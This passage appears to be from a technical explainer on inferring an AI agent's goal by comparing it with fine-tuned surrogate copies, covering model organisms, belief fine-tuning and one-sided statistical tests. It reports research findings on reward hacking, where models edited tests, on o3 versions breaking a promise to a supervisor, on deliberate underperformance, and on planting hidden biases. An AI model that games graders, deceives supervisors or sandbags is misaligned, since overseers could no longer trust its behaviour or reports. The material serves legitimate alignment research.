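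In the note's comments, one of AuditBench's developers said that the team had trained the models without reasoning, in a chat format with no reasoning block, and that this probably explained the fall to 56%. The developer added that the team's main results came from the Llama models, not Qwen, and that similar failures in model organisms trained to reason would be somewhat surprising. Another commenter had found that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on answers with empty reasoning blocks could destroy its ability to reason, and that even LoRA training sometimes made its reasoning strange.

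Another commenter called most of the evidence weak, except perhaps the loss of coherent preferences. The commenter argued that the drops in MMLU scores were very small, and that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. Arcadia Alignment had also counted the organisms' less accurate predictions of ordinary web text as damage, but the commenter considered this a poor measure for chat models.

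These replies weaken the claim that model organisms are broken in general, but they are less reassuring for surrogate comparison. If the target reasons before it acts and its copies have learned not to, the copies differ from the target in skill, whatever the cause. At a minimum, if the target uses reasoning, the training examples should include it, as Højmark and colleagues' examples did.

### Keeping a copy close to the original

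Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should compare every organism with its base model, the model before fine-tuning, in three respects:

- **Behavior:** how often the organism shows the planted behavior when it should, and how often it does so when the trigger is absent. A gem surrogate that turns left even in mazes without a gem may have learned a direction instead of a goal.
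- **Capability:** its general knowledge, its knowledge of the relevant field, and its chat quality, which another language model scores on a benchmark called MT-Bench.
- **Naturalness:** whether a judge can distinguish its written reasoning from the base model's, and whether the change in its internal activity gives away what the training was for.

They applied these criteria to 80 small organisms that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about which cars to buy. Relative to the base model, chat quality was 85.7% and the naturalness of reasoning was 46.7%. The second figure may be unusually low because training taught these models to answer with a single "yes" or "no". But checking only whether the models followed the hidden rule would have missed both problems.

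Wang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by retraining the same rules with direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a given response, whereas DPO raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. For a gem surrogate, the training data might pair a run that fetches the key with one that heads for the coin.

The researchers then built organisms from Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three medical biases, such as recommending more aggressive treatment for younger patients. Among the organisms that reliably learned their bias, those trained with DPO kept a larger share of the base model's medical accuracy for all three biases. The share was larger by about 10 to 17 percentage points.

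Mixing ordinary chat data into the training, a remedy other researchers recommended, made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The organisms picked up the style of the added data. In one set, 11.1% of their reasoning contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model.

The most effective remedy was to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) × W_base + q × W_tuned

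Here q runs from 0, which restores the base model, to 1, which keeps the fine-tuned model unchanged. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.70, q = 0.8 gives 0.66. With a LoRA adapter, the investigator only has to multiply the adapter's contribution by q.

In one organism with the age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as in the unmerged model, but at 0.6 and below it fell below the researchers' minimum. As q decreased across the range they tested, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's, and the naturalness of reasoning rose from 91% to 100%. Lowering q could therefore achieve only part of that improvement before the bias became too weak.

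Merging a surrogate with its base model, the target, restores the target's skills but may also restore its original goal, which is unknown. Wang and colleagues did not face this risk because they knew that their base model lacked the planted bias, so merging with it could only weaken the bias. With a surrogate, the investigator has to verify the planted goal again after merging.

The criteria are also only proxies. Wang and colleagues warn that developers could optimize for them without making an organism more realistic. High scores for knowledge and chat don't show that a copy can still plan a route to a key, so the investigator also needs skill tests that resemble the tasks used in the comparison.

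### Changing beliefs instead of goals

The investigator can change only the copies' beliefs instead of giving each copy a new goal, so that the copies keep the target's goal and skills. Højmark and colleagues did this to measure *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend. The researchers therefore made copies that believed the grader and the developers wanted opposite things.

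They changed the beliefs through *synthetic-document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on machine-written articles, memos and papers that treat a false claim as true. In the simplest experiments, the claims concerned harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or an explicit loop. The first copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developers prefer loops, and the second learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI system acting on them, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

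If f is the use of comprehensions and R is how often a copy does this, then

grader gap = R(grader wants f, developers want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, developers want f)

A model that follows the grader uses comprehensions often in the first copy and rarely in the second, so its gap is large and positive. A model that follows the developers has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero.

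The method needs two opposing parties because models generalize from one party's preference to another's. In early trials with a single party, an organism that wanted to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European Union law favored comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law and started using comprehensions, so the change in its behavior did not reveal whom it wanted to please.

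Højmark and colleagues also report the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can get only slightly closer to that limit. A rise from 50% to 91% and a rise from 98% to 99.8% both multiply the odds by about ten, so they are about the same size in log-odds.

### Tests of the belief method

The researchers first tried the method on their three organisms, whose goals they knew. On short Python tasks, every organism favored the party it was trained to please over each of the others. The one trained to please the grader favored the grader over the user by 81 percentage points.

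The results were less clear on three other coding evaluations, where the organism trained to please the user leaned slightly toward the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the organism rather than the method, because gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader before training and this organism had learned its goal least well. Their explanation is plausible, but a method biased toward the grader could produce the same result. Training did shift the measured preference toward the user compared with the original model, which supports their explanation.

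A more independent test used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward hack. Redwood had rewarded them whenever their code passed a set of tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version, and from 2 to 15 points for the other model, Kimi K2.5. The larger increase for gpt-oss-120b matches Redwood's earlier impression that it had learned reward hacking more strongly.

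Højmark and colleagues then studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, but could complete the task only by using it. A late version broke the promise in 87% of runs if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and in 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

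The late version is also more capable, so it might have learned the documents better. The researchers considered this and other explanations and found none adequate. The coding-style experiments give their view some support, because gaps between the grader and other parties grew during training, while gaps among those other parties changed comparatively little. Better recall of the documents should have increased both.

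### How far the belief method keeps skill fixed

Both copies in the belief method go through nearly the same training, so damage that affects them equally tends to cancel out when the investigator subtracts one rate from the other. But the investigator measures the fine-tuned copies and draws a conclusion about the original model. Apollo Research, which carried out the study with OpenAI, lists this gap among its open problems. For example, training on documents might undo some of a model's safety training, so a copy could misbehave in ways the original would not.

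A copy may also learn something other than the intended belief. In a separate experiment, Apollo Research trained Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored too well on a test, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. It sometimes did, but because it believed that its abilities had already been removed and that it was no longer smart enough to do well. An investigator who saw only the scores could have mistaken this for an attempt to protect its abilities.

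Apollo Research suggests running the original and the copy on a large, varied set of prompts and checking whether the new belief alone explains every difference between them. The researchers had not yet made such a broad comparison.

A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. On difficult tasks, the copies sometimes focused on the work and never recalled what the grader rewarded, although they could say what it rewarded when asked directly. Such a copy would show little reward-seeking even if the original model were strongly motivated to satisfy the grader.

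### Access to weights and leftover goals

These methods require the ability to fine-tune the target, and averaging weights also requires access to the weights. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, but outside investigators who study a closed model depend on its developer for this access. Højmark and colleagues could study the versions of o3 only because OpenAI took part in the research.

A more basic problem is that a copy may keep the target's original goal alongside the new one. Suppose the target wants the gem, and the copy that should want the coin reverts to seeking the gem in half of its runs. At the junction, a competent coin-seeker goes right 60% of the time and a competent gem-seeker 95% of the time, so this copy goes right about 78% of the time. Five right turns by the target would then favor the gem by less than 3 to 1, instead of 10 to 1. If every copy behaves like the target, comparing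 them provides no evidence about the target's goal.

Some evidence suggests that old preferences survive fine-tuning. Earlier model organisms that Højmark and colleagues built from gpt-oss-120b often reverted to OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions come first. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning on relatively little data probably instills surface patterns more than deep preferences.

A planted goal can also fade during further training if the same LoRA adapter is used for both the goal and a later set of beliefs. Apollo Research recommends merging the goal adapter into the model's weights, then training a second adapter for the beliefs.

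The investigator can look for a leftover goal by running the copies on tasks unlike those in their training. If copies with different planted goals all drift toward the same behavior, the goal they inherited may be the cause, although a shared habit or missing skill could also explain it. The investigator could also build the copies from a version of the target saved before it acquired its goal, if the developer kept one and knows when the target acquired the goal. But an earlier version usually has fewer skills, so this would bring back the capability gap.

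## What can be concluded when the target outperforms every surrogate

An investigator who cannot fine-tune the target, or whose copies keep the target's old goal, may have only surrogates that are weaker than the target. These surrogates predict the target's next actions poorly, but their scores are still informative. If a weak agent collects the coin in most trials, a stronger agent whose goal is the coin should collect it at least as often. This combination of confidence about outcomes and uncertainty about actions is called Vingean uncertainty.

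### A one-sided test

The test needs one assumption, a number ξ (the Greek letter xi). It is the furthest the target would fall short of the best possible value if a candidate goal G were its goal. With every value V computed under G's reward function, the argument has three steps:

1. If the target pursues G, then V_best − V_target ≤ ξ.
2. No agent can do better than the best, so V_surrogate ≤ V_best.
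3. Therefore, if the target pursues G, V_surrogate − V_target ≤ ξ.

If a surrogate scores more than ξ higher than the target under G, the investigator can reject G as the target's goal. The surrogate doesn't have to behave like the target. Any policy's score under G is a lower bound on the best achievable score, so the investigator should use the highest score from any surrogate, even one built for another goal.

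The reverse result does not confirm G, because the lower bound may be loose. Suppose a weak surrogate gets the gem out of the locked room in 5% of trials and the target does so in 4%. The surrogate leads by only one point, but a competent gem-seeker might succeed in 98% of trials, so the target may not be pursuing the gem. A high score can also be a by-product of another goal, as when an agent heading for the exit collects a coin on its way.

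### Three coins in ten trials

Suppose the coin surrogate gets the coin in 70% of trials, while the target gets it in 3 of 10. If the reward is 1 for getting the coin and there is no discounting, a policy's value is its success rate. A target that wants the coin and is at least as skilled as the surrogate should succeed at least 70% of the time. If its success rate were exactly 70%, the probability of three or fewer successes in ten trials would be about 1%.

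The answer depends on how much allowance the investigator makes for the target's mistakes. By the argument above, a coin-seeking target succeeds at a rate of at least 0.70 − ξ:

| Assumed ξ | Lowest success rate for a coin-seeker | Chance of 3 or fewer in 10 | Chance of 12 or fewer in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 60% | 5.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 17% | 0.8% |

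When both agents are far from perfect, assuming equal skill gives a stricter test than using ξ. If the best possible rate is 100% and the target would reach 75% by trying, ξ has to be 0.25, and the lowest rate falls to 45%. An investigator with good evidence that the target is at least as skilled as the surrogate can keep the lowest rate at 70%.

The surrogate's rate is an estimate, with a standard error of 4.6 points if it comes from 70 successes in 100 trials. Lowering the rate by two standard errors, to about 61%, raises the probability of the target's result from 1% to almost 5%.

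Repeating the test in many mazes can make the investigator more likely to discard the target's true goal. If the investigator rejects a goal after a single result significant at the 1% level in any of 20 independent mazes, the chance of wrongly rejecting the true goal can reach 18%. Testing a longer list of goals does not raise this chance, because at most one goal on the list is the target's.

Rejecting the coin goal also does not show that the target is indifferent to coins, because the test rules out only the reward function on the list. A target that values a coin at 1 and a gem at 3 will often leave the coin behind.

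### When the test rejects the right goal

The test can reject the target's actual goal if any of three premises is false:

- **The target is skilled enough at this particular task.** Being stronger overall is not sufficient. GPT-OSS-20B made mistakes on a third of its moves in the densest mazes, where a simple search algorithm makes none. The investigator can estimate ξ by putting the coin and the gem side by side. If the target reaches them in 95% of those trials, it falls at most 5 points short of perfect, and ξ = 0.05 is a reasonable assumption for other mazes of the same difficulty.
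- **The target makes a real effort.** The models that Everitt and colleagues tested often took fewer measurements than they could have. An agent that is still learning may also act at random to explore. According to *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), an agent that appears irrational may in fact be rational but deceptive, so a low score can be deliberate.
- **Nothing outside the reward function matters to the target.** A coin-seeker may skip a distant coin if its instructions tell it to finish quickly, or if it expects a larger hoard in the next maze. The investigator can check by changing the instructions and the number of mazes.

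A rejection therefore means that either the target does not pursue the goal or one of these premises is false.

### The set of goals that remain possible

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied the same inequality using an exact planner instead of a weak surrogate. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the observed agent's behavior is optimal or, in a looser version, within a known amount of optimal.

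Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, propose measuring the shortfall for one reward function at a time. In their example, an agent that can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup chooses the muffin. One candidate reward function assigns 0.99 to the muffin and 1 to the cake, and a second assigns 0 to the muffin and 1 to the cake. The muffin is not optimal under either, so a strict test rejects both. But the shortfall is only 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second, so the first describes the agent much better. A third, which assigns 0.99 to the muffin and 1 to the soup, fits as well as the first, because the choice of muffin doesn't show whether the agent prefers cake or soup.

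Checking individual rewards is also more practical than finding the whole set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the whole set can require at least one observation of the agent for every possible state, even in environments with a simple structure. Their method avoids this by estimating, for each reward, the agent's average score from its recorded runs and the best possible score from a planner that has explored the environment.

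Suppose the two estimates together give the shortfall to within 0.03, and ξ is 0.10. If the investigator rejects only rewards with an estimated shortfall above 0.13, the true goal survives, and every surviving reward has a true shortfall of at most 0.16. With a weak surrogate, the only guarantee is that the true goal survives, provided the investigator allows for sampling error. Goals that the target is pursuing very badly or not at all may survive too.

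### Combining several imperfect agents

A limit on how far an agent falls short of optimal can be informative in itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an investigator who observes one optimal agent and several weaker ones with the same goal. In every state, each weaker agent falls short of the optimal one by at most a known amount ξ.

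In the simplest example, the optimal agent chooses action A₁ and a weaker one chooses A₂, after which both behave identically. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal agent's choice shows only that A₁ is worth at least as much as A₂, so the difference could be anything from 0 to 1. If the weaker agent falls short by at most ξ = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.1. Weaker agents narrow the set of possible rewards most when they behave differently from the optimal agent but do almost as well. They add nothing if they behave identically, or if ξ is as large as the biggest possible difference in value, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 for a discount factor γ of 0.9. The investigator also needs observations of every agent, and an agent's rarely chosen actions take many observations to estimate.

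An investigator studying an unknown target has no agent that is certain to be optimal for the target's goal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop that requirement. They assign each observed agent k its own maximum shortfall εₖ and keep the rewards that satisfy every limit:

best score under r − agent k's score under r ≤ εₖ, for every k

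Each new agent can only remove rewards from the set. If all the limits are correct, the true reward is never removed. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards come close to explaining optimal behavior if some mixture of the observed agents is nearly optimal. They also prove that this can happen even when every agent performs poorly, provided the agents' different strengths rule out all the badly wrong rewards.

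The test of the second result used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each agent knew only one of them. The error of an inferred reward was how far the truly optimal behavior fell short of the best possible under that reward, so 0 is ideal. As the number of agents rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error of a standard method, which assigns high rewards to frequent actions, barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treated the agents' shared ignorance of most shortcuts as a preference.

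For surrogate comparison, the observed agents could be saved versions of the target from different points in training. Each version gives a one-sided test, and a candidate goal has to pass all of them. This works only if the versions share a goal, which is doubtful if the target acquired its goal late in training.

A reward function that gives the same amount for everything passes every test, because all behavior is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues exclude such rewards with extra conditions, such as a preference for rewards under which the observed agents clearly beat a poor baseline. A milder version of the problem affects short lists of goals. Dividing a reward function by 100 leaves the goal unchanged but also divides the surrogate's lead by 100, which may bring the lead below ξ. The investigator should therefore express ξ as a share of each reward's range, for example from a random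 agent's score to the best known score.

The right limits are often unknown, so Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them. If there are only a few candidate goals, the investigator can calculate the surrogate's lead for each one, which is the smallest ξ at which that goal is not ruled out.

### Predicting the target in a new setting

An investigator who has narrowed the list to one goal may still be unable to predict the target's behavior in other environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives the limits of such predictions for an agent whose goal is known. The paper assumes that the agent makes the decision its internal model of the world predicts will best achieve that goal, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees these effects but not the model.

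In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and wants patients to recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery. In the new setting, another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the training patients had. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond at that level, so the AI may believe almost anything about them. The smallest advantage it could expect from treatment 1 over treatment 0 is

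P(this level and recovery | treatment 1) + P(this level and no recovery | treatment 0) − 1

With the example's numbers, the smallest possible advantage is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and the largest is 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

Prediction becomes possible when the new setting resembles the old one. Suppose instead that 90% of the training patients had this blood pressure, and that 80% of them recovered with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is then 0.72 + 0.72 − 1, or 0.44, so the AI will not choose treatment 0. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no amount of past behavior can rule out any decision.

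Two of the paper's extensions matter for surrogate comparison. In the first, the agent is only approximately rational, so the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by more than a fixed margin, which plays the same role as ξ. In the second, the agent has learned a substitute for the intended goal, which widens the range of possible values for treatment 1's advantage. That range is −0.64 to 0.82 if the agent's learned criterion for health agrees with the medical marker in at least 90% of the cases that the marker counts as healthy, and −1 to 1 if no relationship between the two is known.

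The one-sided test is also less reliable in unfamiliar settings. A target that wants the coin but has false beliefs about the maze may score badly even when it tries hard, so the test is most reliable in mazes like those the target has already mastered.

### Allowing for none of the listed goals

As a catch-all for behavior that fits no listed goal, Orseau and colleagues used the purely reactive object, which they call a *device*. They did not have to specify its reactions in advance, because the calculation averages over all possible probabilities for each one. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to a path, so lower numbers mean a better fit:

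| Observed path | Device | Agent with a listed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Direct route to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes goal midway, one goal assumed | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Same path, changes of goal allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The slow route to the blue balloon still looks like the work of an agent, since a device would be very unlikely to get there at all. For the path with a change of goal, the calculation favored "device" until the researchers allowed for switching, even though both balloons were on the list of goals. A verdict of "device" can therefore mean that an agent pursued a listed goal in an unlisted way.

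On the random path, Orseau and colleagues' calculation gives the device a probability of 92%, although guessing uniformly among the four directions would score 138.6, better than either hypothesis. An investigator should therefore compare every hypothesis with random guessing as well as with the other hypotheses.

The same kind of catch-all would have helped at the junction, where the weak gem surrogate led to odds of 243 to 1 for the coin. Suppose the catch-all turns right with a fixed but unknown probability, and every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand. Its probability of making five right turns is 1/6, or about 0.17, compared with 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, for the coin surrogate. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, the catch-all has a probability of 68% after five right turns and the coin has 32%. After ten right turns, the catch-all reaches 94%. The investigator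 then knows that no surrogate fits well, but not whether the target has an unlisted goal or is seeking the gem in a way the surrogate never learned.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the fitted rationality coefficient β to detect when a goal is missing from a robot's list. The robot treats a goal as missing if the best-fitting β is low for every goal on the list. In one example, a robot carrying a cup has three goals on its list, which are moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. When a person guided the robot's arm to keep the cup near the table, the robot identified the goal with fairly high confidence, even though the person's movements were imprecise. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's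 body, an unlisted goal, β was low for every listed goal.

The flag is less reliable when the list of goals is long and flexible, because some goal on it will then explain almost any single demonstration, and whatever that goal leaves unexplained will look like noise. Bobu and colleagues say that only many more demonstrations can solve this, since no wrong goal will explain all of them.

### Score the behavior before rejecting a goal

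When the target outperforms every surrogate, the investigator should work out what its behavior achieved under each candidate reward. Ramírez and Geffner's method follows this principle because it counts near-optimal behavior as evidence for a goal, as *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) explains. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) similarly rates observed actions by how efficiently they use resources toward each goal. An efficient route therefore counts as evidence for a goal even if the surrogate would have taken a different route.

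Suppose the investigator lets the target finish 100 runs at the junction instead of recording only its first turn. The list now includes a third goal, picking up the key. With invented scores and ξ = 0.10, the results are:

| Candidate goal | Best surrogate's score | Target's score | Surrogate's lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.91 | Rejected |
| Get the gem | 0.08 | 0.93 | −0.85 | Stands |
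| Pick up the key | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | Stands |

The first turns had favored the coin, but the outcomes rule it out. The target is far better at getting the gem than the surrogate that was supposed to represent that goal, so the gem remains a candidate, and the target's unexpected moves probably reflect a different strategy. Scoring outcomes would also have kept mean velocity as a candidate in the highway merge, where the car raised the average by stopping on the ramp. In both cases, the investigator has to apply the reward function exactly as written, because a loophole can earn a high score without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage.

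The key also remains a possible goal, perhaps only because an agent seeking the gem needs the key to open the door. The next test should distinguish the two goals, for example by leaving the door open. A target whose goal is the gem will then walk past the key.

If the investigator rejects every goal on the list, the target may have an unlisted goal, or one of the three premises may be false. The investigator can use the recorded runs to come up with new candidates but has to test them on fresh runs, because a goal written to fit the recorded runs will fit them whether or not the target pursues it.

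### What to report

A reader can check a one-sided test only if the report includes:

- the surrogate's score and the target's score under each candidate reward, with the number of trials
- the assumed ξ, its scale, and the skill tests that support it
- the goals left standing, including "none of the listed goals"

Stating the largest ξ at which each rejection still holds is also useful, because a reader may rate the target's skill lower than the investigator does. For the coin goal, assuming a surrogate success rate of exactly 70% and using a 5% threshold, 3 successes in 10 trials support rejection only up to a ξ of about 0.09. With 12 successes in 40 trials, the rejection holds up to about 0.25, so a reader who thinks the target might fall 20 percentage points short of the best possible rate should still accept the rejection.
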